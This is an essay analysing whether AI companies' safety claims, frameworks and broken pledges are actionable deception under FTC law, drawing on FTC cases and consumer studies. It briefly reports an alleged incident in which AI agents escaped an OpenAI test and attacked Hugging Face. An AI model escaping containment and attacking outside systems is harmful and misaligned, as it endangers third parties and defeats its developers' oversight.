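# Whether misleading AI safety claims and broken safety commitments are actionable deception

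## What AI companies promise about safety, and what the law calls deception

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) publish a great deal about safety, including the tests they run before releasing a model, how they monitor it, and the conditions under which they would hold it back. Most of this disclosure is voluntary, but it still must not be deceptive. In the United States, the main federal rule against deception is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5, and the states have similar laws.

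In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) got out of a test at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. California sued OpenAI in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misleadingly assured the public that it ran such tests "under strict control and with constant oversight". These allegations are so far unproven. In a deception case like this one, the state has to prove both what the company's agents did and that its statements were misleading.

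### Five kinds of safety statement

Safety claims come in roughly five kinds, and the kind affects how a regulator or court is likely to read them.

The most familiar safety claims are marketing. One start-up planned to train AI models to use every API in the world (APIs are the interfaces programs use to communicate with each other) and advertised this as the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl (2022) criticized this line in *Safetywashing*. It is hard to say what evidence would prove such a claim false.

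A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will test for and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the International AI Safety Report. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". It is unclear, even from a company's own descriptions, how firmly its framework binds it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as "a public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Nine months later, Anthropic (2026) introduced version 3.0 as a "voluntary framework". The two descriptions are compatible, and a company can still mislead people with a statement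 it had no obligation to make.

Companies also publish a report with each major model, often called a "system card". In its report on GPT-5.3-Codex, a February 2026 coding model, OpenAI interpreted its Preparedness Framework as requiring extra safeguards only where high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked that ability. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking the framework. OpenAI disagreed but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Claims in a system card concern one model at one date, so they are usually easier to check than claims in a framework.

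Executives also make safety statements in interviews and posts, where they appear without the system card's qualifications. Fortune noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the same coding model the first to reach "high" risk for cybersecurity on the company's scale.

Lastly, AI companies have made pledges to governments, chiefly to the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit in 2024. In a progress report on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) cited its Preparedness Framework and said it planned to publish a revised version later that year. Such pledges are addressed first to officials, which matters because the legal test for deception is written around consumers.

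These kinds overlap. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a web page from November 2026, explains to general readers how the company contains models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and monitors them. The page covers the subject matter of a safety framework, but it appears where customers will look.

### "Safety-washing"

Critics use "safetywashing" for safety claims that a company's practice does not match. Scholl proposed the term in July 2022, modeling it on "greenwashing", Jay Westerveld's word for passing off a company or product as kinder to the environment than it is. Westerveld applied it to hotels that asked guests to reuse towels for the planet's sake and so saved on laundry. Scholl may not have been the first to use "safetywashing", since a commenter on the post remembered hearing it among AI ethics researchers in 2018. Vaintrob (2023), in *Beware safety-washing*,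 defined it as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe or that safety is a high priority for a company. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, apply the word to research in their own field that presents ordinary gains in a model's capability as gains in safety.

Safety-washing is an accusation with no legal definition, and it covers conduct that the law of deception may not reach. Vaintrob's list of tactics includes picking whichever approach to safety is most convenient, and setting up a safety team, showing it to the press and giving it little power. A company could do both without publishing a false sentence. Scholl also allows that some of the hotels' towel signs come from people who sincerely care.

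### The FTC's test

The FTC (1983) explained what it means by deception in its *Policy Statement on Deception*, a letter to a House committee chairman that drew together decades of decided cases. Two commissioners dissented. Although the letter is a policy statement rather than a statute, later FTC decisions start from it and some courts have looked to it for guidance, according to the legal reference work *Deceptive and Unfair Practices*. The agency now applies the same law to AI. In July 2026, the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement under which AI companies could violate Section 5 by steering their systems' outputs toward undisclosed ideological aims, contrary to what they had told consumers expressly or by implication. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wants existing law enforced against conduct involving AI "no differently" from any other conduct, as quoted in *FTC Evaluating Deceptive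 Artificial Intelligence Claims* (DiResta, 2025).

Under the FTC's 1983 statement, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material.

**A representation or omission likely to mislead.** When a company makes an express claim, its words establish what it claimed, and the dispute is over whether the claim is true. To identify implied claims, the FTC reads the whole document and considers how statements are placed together. Listerine's label put "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" just before a line about colds and sore throats, and the Commission found that the label thereby implied that the mouthwash could prevent and cure them. A statement that a company monitors its models might similarly imply that it monitors all of them, even if its monitoring is only partial. In *Pacing model development in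 an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that its earlier monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

An objective claim also implies that the seller has a reasonable basis for it, so a seller who lacks one deceives consumers even if the claim is true. Lawyers call the required evidence "substantiation". An omission is deceptive only if the missing fact is needed to keep a claim, or a reasonable expectation, from misleading consumers. The 1983 statement states that some omissions are lawful even when the information would have helped consumers.

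A small 2025 case illustrates how the element applies to an AI product. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and told customers it had developed the tool on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the underlying model's training suited it only to academic writing, and Workado settled, as DiResta recounts. Buyers could not have seen the difference by looking at the tool, and most safety statements likewise concern what a company did out of sight.

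**The reasonable consumer.** A seller is not liable for every unreasonable reading of its claims. The 1983 statement borrows an example from a 1963 decision: a few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but a baker can still sell it under that name. But a claim need only mislead a significant minority of reasonable consumers, and if it has two reasonable meanings, one of them false, the seller is liable for the false one. The test is the net impression, the message an ordinary reader takes from the whole, so accurate fine print may not correct a false headline. The FTC generally does not pursue "puffery", which is praise so exaggerated that ordinary consumers do not take it seriously, or honest opinions whose source and limits consumers understand.

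If the seller addresses a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would respond. It would read an advertisement for a cure aimed at terminally ill patients as one of those patients would, and a drug advertisement aimed at doctors as a doctor would. This standard can help an AI company, because a researcher who reads its safety framework will notice hedges that a chatbot user would miss. It can also hurt the company, because the researcher will expect it to use a phrase such as "High capability threshold" in an exact sense.

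A claim is **material** if it is likely to affect a consumer's choice of a product or conduct regarding it. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve health or safety are material. In *Firestone*, a 1972 case about tires, it said it had always demanded "scrupulous accuracy" on safety. The company can try to rebut the presumption. Where no presumption applies, the FTC may need evidence of materiality, such as a reliable consumer survey, credible testimony, or a higher price than that of a comparable product without the advertised feature.

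*Firestone* fits much of AI safety awkwardly, though. A tire that fails injures the buyer or others in the car, while many AI safety policies address the risk that a model helps a stranger mount a cyberattack or make a weapon. It is far from obvious that subscribers choose between chatbots based on that risk.

None of the three elements concerns the company's state of mind. A manager who sincerely but wrongly tells customers that the company monitors every test run has still made a misrepresentation. But the FTC presumes that consumers' reading of a claim was reasonable if the seller intended it, and that a claim was material if the seller knew or should have known it was false. Honesty matters directly for opinions, because an opinion the speaker does not hold is actionable.

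The FTC also does not have to identify a victim. The test is whether a statement is likely to mislead, and Free Press (2026), an advocacy group, accepted in comments to the agency that no particular consumer need actually have been deceived. The Commission also "need not prove actual injury to consumers", according to an advertising-law outline from the New York Intellectual Property Law Association (NYIPLA, 2019). This is because the 1983 statement treats injury and materiality as one concept, so injury is likely if people would have chosen differently without the deception.

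Three related areas of law differ from Section 5's ban on deception. Section 5's ban on unfairness requires no misleading statement, but it does require substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. State consumer protection statutes resemble Section 5, but state attorneys general and often private plaintiffs can enforce them, and violations sometimes carry fines. In its suit against OpenAI, California seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of its Unfair Competition Law, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Securities fraud law protects people who buy and sell investments, and under the main federal rule a plaintiff must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about it.

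### An invented claim

Suppose a company sells chatbot subscriptions and claims on its sales page that "every model is tested by outsiders before release". Over the year it released ten models, and outside testers examined nine. The company skipped outside testing for the tenth because it was a smaller, cheaper version of a model the testers had already seen. The testers had four days to examine the ninth and found serious problems, but their contract forbade them to publish their findings.

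The FTC's easiest argument concerns the tenth model, because "every" allows no exceptions and the claim describes a past and present practice that somebody can check. The company might reply that by "model" it meant a family of models. That reply fails if a significant minority of reasonable subscribers would take the word to cover whatever they were paying to use.

Every word of the ninth is true, so the FTC would have to show that it implies something more, such as that the testing was thorough or that the model passed. The FTC could also argue that leaving out the contract and the bad results was deceptive. Real arrangements show how much a phrase like "tested by outsiders" can leave out. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four outside assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) and has protocols on the scope of their work, their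 conflicts of interest and the timing of publication. A reader needs those terms, not just the slogan, to judge what the testing is worth.

When a company writes that "every model will be tested by outsiders", the only thing to check on the day of publication is whether it means it. If it did mean it but dropped the practice a year later to save time, it is unclear whether it deceived anyone. The FTC's 1983 statement on deception counts failure to perform promised services as a deceptive practice, but a line in a policy that the company may rewrite is not clearly a promised service. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, and that it substantially revised its policy in February 2026. The nearest precedents involve companies that broke privacy promises or missed environmental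 goals. If the company instead wrote "we believe our outside testing is the best in the industry", it would call the claim opinion or puffery.

The FTC has an initial advantage on materiality because the claim is express and concerns safety. It can add that businesses usually put claims on a sales page because they think customers care about them. The company would answer with a survey showing that subscribers choose on price and quality. It would also point out that the outsiders were looking for help with bioweapons, which endanger the world at large but pose little particular danger to subscribers.

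The legal treatment of a safety statement also depends heavily on where it appears. A letter to a government has no obvious consumer audience. If the statement appears in a chief executive's speech about AI policy, the company would invoke the First Amendment and argue that the speech was not commercial. The FTC (2016) confined an earlier policy statement on advertising to commercial speech. Securities fraud law becomes relevant if the statement appears in a document for shareholders. A statement in a safety framework may fall under California's SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026 and requires major AI companies to publish such frameworks and follow them.

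Somebody must also be willing and able to sue. The FTC can decline to act, and a subscriber who sues on her own will usually have to show a loss, perhaps that she paid more than she would have if she had known the tenth model was untested. If the company had never mentioned outside testing, neither she nor the FTC would have a statement to challenge as deceptive, and the FTC would have to argue instead that releasing an untested model was unfair.

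## When a safety statement is a fact, a promise, an opinion or puffery

An AI company might write on one web page that it monitors its agents, that it will monitor the next generation more closely, that it considers its monitoring adequate, and that safety is at the heart of everything it does. Each statement makes a different kind of claim, so each can be false in a different way, though the last perhaps cannot be false at all.

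### What each kind of statement asserts

A statement of fact is a claim about the present or past that evidence can disprove. "We monitor our agents" is false if the company doesn't monitor them. Puffery is too vague to check. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026), a think tank's filing with the FTC, quotes a federal appeals court's explanation that puffery is not "a specific and measurable claim, capable of being proved false". "Safety is at the heart of everything we do" is almost certainly puffery.

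An opinion expresses the speaker's belief or judgment without claiming certainty, but it can still deceive. The FTC will act if the speaker doesn't hold the opinion or misrepresents its basis or their own qualifications, or if listeners reasonably take it to imply a fact. The agency generally treats an expert's opinion as a statement of fact, because the common law usually lets consumers rely on experts. That could cover many of the "we believe" sentences in system cards, since a developer's researchers usually know more about their model than anyone else does and may be the only people who have seen all the test results. For example, few readers could check OpenAI's statement that it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy.

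A promise concerns the future, but anyone who makes one also asserts that they now intend to keep it. Lord Justice Bowen, an English judge, observed in 1885 that what a person intends is a fact, just as the condition of their digestion is. A company therefore deceives people if it makes a promise it never intended to keep. A promise also misleads if the company had no means of keeping it, since listeners assume that anyone who makes a serious commitment has grounds for thinking it possible. A company can also mislead people by dropping a promise but leaving it on its website, where readers will take it as a description of what the company does now.

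An abandoned promise is usually the easiest of these to prove, because the evidence is the company's current practice. It is much harder to prove that the executive who made the promise never intended to keep it. In *Tenzer v. Superscope* (1985), a fraud case, the California Supreme Court required more than nonperformance to show this. A budget from the week of the promise with no money for the promised work would help.

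The FTC can more easily challenge a broken promise when it was part of a sale. In *Jay Norris* (1978), it objected to a seller that guaranteed "immediate and prompt" delivery and did not consistently provide it. Atleson (2025), a former FTC lawyer, applies the same reasoning to technology in *Unpacking Notable Details From FTC's 'AI Washing' Cases*. He warns that sellers have no safe harbor for claims about what a product will do someday, or for advertising a feature and later switching it off. Customers in these examples paid for the delivery or the feature, but nobody buys a promise to pause the training of a future model.

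### Substantiation and the FTC's AI cases

A seller must have evidence for an objective claim before making it. A seller who writes "tests prove" must have the tests. If the seller mentions no particular evidence, the FTC decides what would be a reasonable basis by weighing factors including the consequences if the claim is false, the cost of gathering evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field think reasonable. Evidence gathered later may persuade the agency not to sue, or to seek a narrower order, but it does not excuse a seller who had none when it made the claim.

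For a claim about catastrophic risk, these factors conflict. The consequences of error are enormous, which is a reason to demand a lot of evidence, but experts do not agree on how much would be enough. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. A developer could therefore hardly substantiate "our model cannot help anyone build a weapon", though it could substantiate "our testers tried for two weeks and got no useful help".

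By August 2025, according to Atleson, the FTC had brought at least 13 cases since 2023 over allegedly deceptive claims about AI or other automated tools. In some of them, the company had not tested its claims. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to a chatbot it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC treated this slogan as a claim that the chatbot could substitute for a human lawyer. It alleged that DoNotPay never tested whether the chatbot performed at a lawyer's level and hired no attorneys to check its legal features. The company agreed to pay $193,000 without admitting or denying the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

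Workado advertised its AI-text detector as "98 percent" accurate, but independent testing on general-purpose text found 53% accuracy, according to the FTC's complaint. Under the FTC's final order, Workado may make claims about such a tool's effectiveness only if it has reliable evidence at the time.

The FTC sued Air AI in August 2025, citing the product's performance as evidence against its advertising. The company said its AI agent would replace businesses' sales staff and had "infinite memory" and "perfect recall". The FTC alleged that the agent often could not place outbound calls or take down an email address, according to DLA Piper's *FTC's latest AI-washing case* (2025). Some buyers of Air AI's products and coaching reportedly lost as much as $250,000.

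The case closest to AI safety is the FTC's case against Evolv, which sold AI-powered weapons scanners to schools. According to the FTC, Evolv claimed that the scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. After school officials raised the sensitivity, half the alarms were false. The scanners could apparently detect more weapons only by raising more false alarms. An AI developer faces a similar trade-off when it trains a model to refuse dangerous requests but not innocent ones, and it needs evidence of both if it claims to have achieved both.

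The FTC also challenged how Evolv described its testing. Evolv had promoted a report from a sports-security center as validation by "a trusted, fully independent third party". *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarizes the complaint's allegations that Evolv had helped the center design the experiment, worked with it to remove negative findings, and sponsored luncheons at its conferences. Ferguson, then a commissioner, supported the complaint in full. The settlement bars Evolv from misrepresenting its tests or their results.

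DoNotPay, Workado and Evolv all settled, so these cases show what the FTC is willing to allege rather than what a court would accept. Most of the claims were also about performance, which customers could judge to some extent once they had the product. Evolv's claim about its testing more closely resembles most AI safety statements, because a school could not have found out who had helped edit the test report by using the scanner.

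### Half-truths, hedges and the right to revise

Apart from the words "fully independent", Evolv's claim about its testing was a half-truth. An outside body did produce a report, but Evolv left out facts that would have changed how a buyer interpreted it. The FTC can act on a half-truth because it judges the net impression, which it also considers when deciding whether a statement is a fact, a promise, an opinion or puffery. Jay Norris, the seller with the delivery guarantees, also advertised a television antenna as an "electronic miracle" and argued that this was puffery. The FTC accepted that people use "miracle" loosely, but found that, alongside the company's other exaggerated claims, the phrase would add to the impression that the antenna was better than other types. By the same reasoning, "safe" might be puffery on a billboard but a factual claim above a list of completed tests.

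Anthropic advertises its Claude models as "safe, accurate, and secure", a phrase the FTC cited in its 2026 proposal on AI accuracy. Szóka and colleagues argue that the FTC cannot judge this claim any more than it could judge Fox News's "Fair and Balanced", a slogan the FTC declined to investigate in 2004. They also cite *Prager University v. Google* (2020), in which a federal appeals court treated YouTube's statements about giving everyone a voice as opinion or puffery. Their argument is strong for accuracy on contested political questions but weaker for security, which auditors routinely assess.

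Szóka and colleagues also accept that the FTC has successfully challenged claims that were easy to disprove. Agora Financial advertised the protocol in its diabetes book as "scientifically proven" to reverse the disease in 28 days. A federal court found the claim actionable because there was no evidence of such testing. An AI company that claimed to have run tests it had not run would be in much the same position, even if nobody could define "safe".

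Szóka and colleagues argue that when OpenAI says it is "working hard" to make its systems more reliable, it is stating an aspiration. That seems right in that the phrase doesn't promise a result. But a company's aim is also a fact about it, so "we aim to test every model" would be false if the company had already decided to skip the small ones. Consumers also have to see a hedge like "aim to." Suppose a company uses those words in its safety framework while its chief executive tells an interviewer that it tests everything. The FTC could consider both statements, and many consumers would have heard only the interview.

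AI companies also often reserve the right to revise their safety frameworks. Such a clause gives readers fair notice that the rules may change, but not that they have changed, and it is no defense for a company that ignored the version it was publishing at the time. In its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the FTC takes a similar view of disclosures about what a model is designed to do. It accepts that a developer may avoid deceiving users by being truthful about its model's aims, but only if the developer makes clear that it is prioritizing objectives users would not expect. A clause such as "We may update this policy from time to time" is far less specific than the disclosure the FTC describes.

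It also matters whether people will see the qualification. In a 1973 case about a contest, the FTC decided that the body of an advertisement corrected a possibly misleading headline, because nobody could enter the contest without reading it. But people can subscribe to ChatGPT without opening the Preparedness Framework, so they may never see a qualification that appears only there.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

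In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It wrote that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. (Compute is computing power.)

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, when its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing half a dozen sources, that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and that the team's computing budget had never come close to 20%. Rost notes that no accountability mechanism was triggered.

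Altman described the pledge differently in a post that August, writing that OpenAI had committed at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". The original announcement partly supports his reading, since OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But the announcement also described the new team's work as additional to OpenAI's existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT, and Altman's version would seem to count that existing work towards the 20%.

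The pledge was partly a statement of fact ("we are dedicating") and partly a promise, and the promise is hard to break. OpenAI has until July 2027 to keep it. The 20% applies to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Its capacity has since grown many times over, so a modest share of what it has now might be enough to fulfill the pledge. Fortune's sources said it was never clear whether the company meant 20% each year, 5% a year, or very little at first and most of it at the end.

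A plaintiff would do better to focus on what OpenAI intended in July 2023. If its internal plans from that month allocated the team far less than the announced share, the pledge was probably misleading from the start. If OpenAI allocated the computing power and later diverted it to products, it may have broken a sincere promise. Altman's later post can be challenged separately, because it describes an existing commitment and an accountant could check whether the company is meeting it. OpenAI never openly announced a change to the pledge, so it would have to argue that nothing changed, not that disclosure cured the problem.

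### Anthropic's revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic, by contrast, announced its changes. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, contained the original commitment to pause if safeguards fell behind. It also provided that the board would approve any revisions and that changes would appear in the document before they took effect.

In version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, Anthropic reduced the protection it promised against insiders stealing its more dangerous models. About a week later, it released Claude Opus 4 under the revised standard. Outside observers said the revision weakened several commitments, according to Rost, and no external body had the power to object. The legal risk arises because Anthropic kept calling the standard "ASL-3" (AI Safety Level 3), and a customer who had read the earlier version might have assumed that the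 term still meant the same thing. Anthropic can answer that it published the narrower definition before it released the model. That is a good answer for anyone who follows the policy closely, and most people who would recognize the term probably do.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. In version 3.0 of the policy, it largely gave up its promise to pause unilaterally, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one careful developer stopped while others carried on. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it committed to publishing regular reports on the risks of its models. Anthropic had hinted at this reasoning in the earlier policy, where it said it might lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent protections.

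The announcement removes the problem for people who read the policy afterwards, because Anthropic no longer tells them that it will pause. It does less for someone who signed a contract or took a job in 2025 partly because of the old promise. The FTC says a seller who makes first contact through deception may break the law even if the buyer later learns the truth. But that rule applies only if the old promise was deceptive when Anthropic made it. The announcement is weak evidence that it was, because a company that never meant to keep the promise could have quietly ignored it instead of rewriting it in public and taking the criticism.

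Critics reasonably reply that a promise to pause is only useful if the company keeps it when pausing would hurt its business. If Anthropic knew in 2023 that it would drop the promise under competitive pressure, then calling its plan a "commitment" was misleading. That argument depends on what Anthropic's leaders expected at the time, which the revision alone cannot establish. Anthropic would point to the procedure for amendments, although saying that it may change how it carries out a commitment is different from saying that it may abandon it.

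### The argument from executives' warnings

Another defense for AI companies is that they never told the public AI was safe. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and executives have repeated such warnings many times since. A company could argue that if the FTC must consider the net impression, it must consider these warnings too, and that no reasonable person who has heard an executive talk about extinction could conclude that the product carries no serious risk.

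The argument has some force against a broad accusation. Someone who complains that a company called its AI "safe" has to explain what "safe" meant when the same people also said that AI might kill everyone. Warnings helped OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation suit over ChatGPT's output. A Georgia court ruled for the company in May 2025, partly because it had disclosed the tool's potential limitations, as Atleson notes.

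In *Walters*, though, the warning covered exactly what went wrong. A warning about extinction contains no information about whether a company monitors its test runs, so it cannot correct a false statement that it does. The warning in the Listerine case was closer to the claim: the makers acknowledged that the mouthwash could not absolutely prevent colds, then promised fewer of them. The FTC held that this acknowledgment did not cure the false message. The agency also sued Evolv in 2024, although the company had told users in 2023 that its scanners would still miss some knives.

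General warnings may make a specific assurance more persuasive. If a skydiving school tells customers that they could die and then says it inspects every parachute, the warning gives them a strong reason to care about the inspections. The warning is not a defense if the school skips those inspections.

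## Whether claims about catastrophic risk matter to people who buy AI products

A misleading safety claim is deceptive under Section 5 only if it is material, meaning likely to affect which product a consumer chooses or how she uses it. A chatbot subscriber has a weaker stake in whether the developer guards its models against theft, or checks that they cannot help someone make a bioweapon, than a student skydiver has in whether her own parachute was inspected. Materiality is therefore usually the hardest element to prove for claims about remote harm to society at large.

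### The FTC's presumptions

The FTC often doesn't have to prove materiality, because it presumes that certain claims matter to consumers. The broadest presumption covers express claims. The FTC took its reasoning from the Supreme Court, which assumed that businesses promote what they believe interests consumers. The Court limited this assumption to cases without "factors that would distort the decision to advertise". An ordinary sales page easily meets that condition. But California now requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, so a company could argue that it published its framework to comply with the law and that the document isn't evidence of what customers want.

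The FTC also infers that a claim is material when the seller meant to imply it. In 1981, it found that American Home Products, the maker of Anacin, had tried to distinguish its painkillers from aspirin, and it took this as strong evidence that buyers would care about the true ingredients. By the same logic, a developer that markets itself as more careful than its rivals will struggle to argue that its customers don't care how careful it is.

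An omission is presumed material if the seller knew, or should have known, that an ordinary consumer would need the missing fact to evaluate the product. Information about catastrophic risk rarely meets that condition, because most people can judge a chatbot as a writing aid without knowing how it scored on a virology test.

Finally, the FTC presumes materiality for claims that bear significantly on health, safety or anything else likely to worry a reasonable consumer.

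A company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. *Novartis Corporation v. Federal Trade Commission*, an appeals court decision from 2000, concerned advertisements implying that Doan's pills relieved back pain better than other painkillers. The FTC had presumed that the claim was material, but Novartis produced evidence against this, so the agency examined expert opinion and consumer studies. It still found the claim material, and the court agreed. Novartis had argued most vigorously that Doan's market share barely grew while the advertisements ran. The court answered that an unsuccessful advertisement can still be deceptive. An AI company therefore could not prove a safety claim immaterial just by showing that its subscriber numbers stayed flat afterward.

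### Whether "safety" includes the safety of strangers

The FTC's 1983 statement does not define "safety". On a narrow reading, the word means only the buyer's own safety. The statement lists safety alongside the purpose, efficacy and cost "of the product or service", and *Firestone*, its main example, concerned tires that could injure the people in the car. On a broader reading, the word also covers other people's safety, because safety is one of several subjects that worry reasonable consumers, and they worry about other people too.

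The FTC has already brought one case in which the buyer was not the person in danger. Schools bought Evolv's weapons scanners, and the scanners' failures put students at risk. Similarly, a driver who buys a car with bad brakes endangers pedestrians as well as herself. But a school is responsible for its students and a driver for her driving, so neither example shows that buyers care about harm they aren't responsible for.

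Catastrophic-risk claims vary in how directly they concern the product a customer buys. If a customer's own AI agent might break into someone else's computers, a claim about the agent's safeguards is about product safety in a fairly ordinary sense, like a claim about a car's brakes. A claim that the model refuses to help with bioweapons is less direct, because the danger comes from some other customer. Claims about models still in the laboratory are the least direct. The attack on Hugging Face began in one of OpenAI's tests, so a statement about how OpenAI contains its tests describes the company's conduct more than anything it sells.

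The presumption that safety claims are material probably covers the customer's agent but probably not the laboratory. It may or may not cover the bioweapons claim. This uncertainty matters mainly for implied claims, because the FTC presumes that express claims are material regardless of who would be harmed.

### The sceptical argument

Suppose the company rebuts the presumption, or that none applies. Its best argument would then run roughly as follows:

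1. People choose AI products for their price and abilities.
2. A catastrophe would harm everyone alike, so a customer gets no special protection by buying from the safer company.
3. People don't pay for a benefit that they would receive anyway.
4. Therefore, a claim about catastrophic risk changes no purchases and is not material.

ICLE, a law and economics research center, accepts in its 2026 comments to the FTC that the agency often presumes express claims to be material, but it doubts that a court would apply that presumption to a slogan such as Grok's "truth-seeking AI companion". It also argues that consumers can test competing chatbots and switch if one disappoints them.

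That last point works for accuracy, which users can partly check for themselves, but not for safeguards against catastrophe, since nobody can learn from using a chatbot how well its developer contains its test runs. The FTC's policy reflects this difference. The agency examines a case closely before suing over a cheap, frequently purchased product that consumers can easily evaluate, because sellers who want repeat customers have little reason to lie about one. A developer that exaggerates its containment would not lose repeat customers for it, at least until something went wrong.

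### How much price and ability explain

Price and ability matter a great deal to people choosing AI services. In *Demand for Conversational AI*, Ash, Capozza and Galletta asked 1,989 Americans to choose among hypothetical services. What the service was for mattered most, and making it free sharply raised interest, but privacy also affected demand.

In June 2026, Zou (2026), for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, asked 1,999 American users of AI assistants to choose six times between two imaginary plans, or to take neither. The plans differed in price, whether people would review the user's conversations, whether the company would train its models on them, and whether answers would contain sponsored content. Avoiding human review was worth $11.20 a month to the average user, avoiding sponsored answers $6.46, and keeping conversations out of training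 $2.97. Respondents named price as their main reason in 38% of choices.

These results show that some people will pay for a company practice that doesn't affect the quality of the answers. But the practices in the experiment affected the user personally, and the plans did not differ in ability or in catastrophic risk. People can also overstate their preferences. Over 80% of the users told Zou they were concerned about how companies use their data, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy.

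A sceptic would expect an even wider gap for catastrophic risk. Zou offers another explanation for the privacy gap, that people often lack the facts. About 60% of users didn't know whether their assistant was trained on their conversations, and those who knew took more steps to protect themselves. If the same is true of safety, consumers may fail to act partly because they don't know what developers do, and a false safety claim would leave them even less informed.

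The study closest to the question of safety itself is *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose between AI systems that displayed different combinations of 11 ethical principles. On average, "non-maleficence", or avoiding harm, came fifth, behind privacy, fairness, transparency and trust. Preferences varied widely, however. The researchers classed 47% of participants as "ethically disengaged", with almost no preference among the principles, and only 8% as "safety conscious", a group that cared about avoiding harm far more than about any other principle.

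This experiment is limited evidence about chatbots because it covered medical, lending and educational systems and attached no prices. Participants gave more weight to avoiding harm in the medical setting and less in the lending one, which suggests that many were thinking of harm to themselves.

People who say they value safety may not reward it when they use a chatbot. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared how much people said they valued safety with the responses they preferred. After correcting for multiple comparisons, it found no reliable link between valuing safety and preferring answers that contained refusals or caution. This is weak evidence about whether users care about catastrophic risk, because a user can resent a chatbot that refuses harmless requests and still want its developer to restrict access to dangerous models.

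*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed 388 engaged chatbot users, recruited mostly through online technology communities, and asked them to rate nine reasons for adopting an assistant. The list did not include safety, so the survey cannot show that users ignore it. It does show that they could easily act on a safety concern, since 82% of those who gave complete answers already used two or more assistants.

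### Paying for benefits that go to other people

Shoppers often pay more for qualities they cannot taste, feel or use, as with cage-free eggs and coffee whose growers are paid more. Some insist on locks made in the United States, a preference the California Supreme Court recognised in *Kwikset* (2011). The third premise of the sceptical argument is therefore false as a general rule about consumers.

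The FTC takes consumers' preferences as given, whether or not they are sensible. It relies on *Algoma Lumber*, a 1934 Supreme Court case about companies that sold yellow pine as white pine. It also cites the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, which accepts that people attach importance to "more-or-less sentimental considerations". A subscriber who wants to give her money to the more careful company has the kind of preference the law protects, even if her choice makes no practical difference.

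The FTC needs evidence that consumers hold the belief it attributes to them. In *Leonard Porter* (1976), it dismissed a complaint about unmarked souvenirs sold in Alaska because its lawyers had not shown that buyers assumed Alaska Natives had made them by hand. An AI company that has said nothing about bioweapons could similarly deny that its customers assume anything about its testing.

The best evidence that AI users react to how a company treats other people comes from a few days in early 2026. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract on February 27 after refusing to loosen its safeguards for military use, and OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. Claude then overtook ChatGPT in US app downloads (Axios, *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, 2026). According to data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower in Lee's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department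 of War* (2026), Americans' uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% on February 28 from the day before, compared with an average daily rise of 9% over the previous month. Claude's US downloads rose 37% on February 27 and another 51% the next day. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's app store grew by 775%.

These percentages make the movement look larger than it was. ChatGPT's daily US users were only 2% below the previous week's level, and Lee put its mobile audience at 60 times Claude's.

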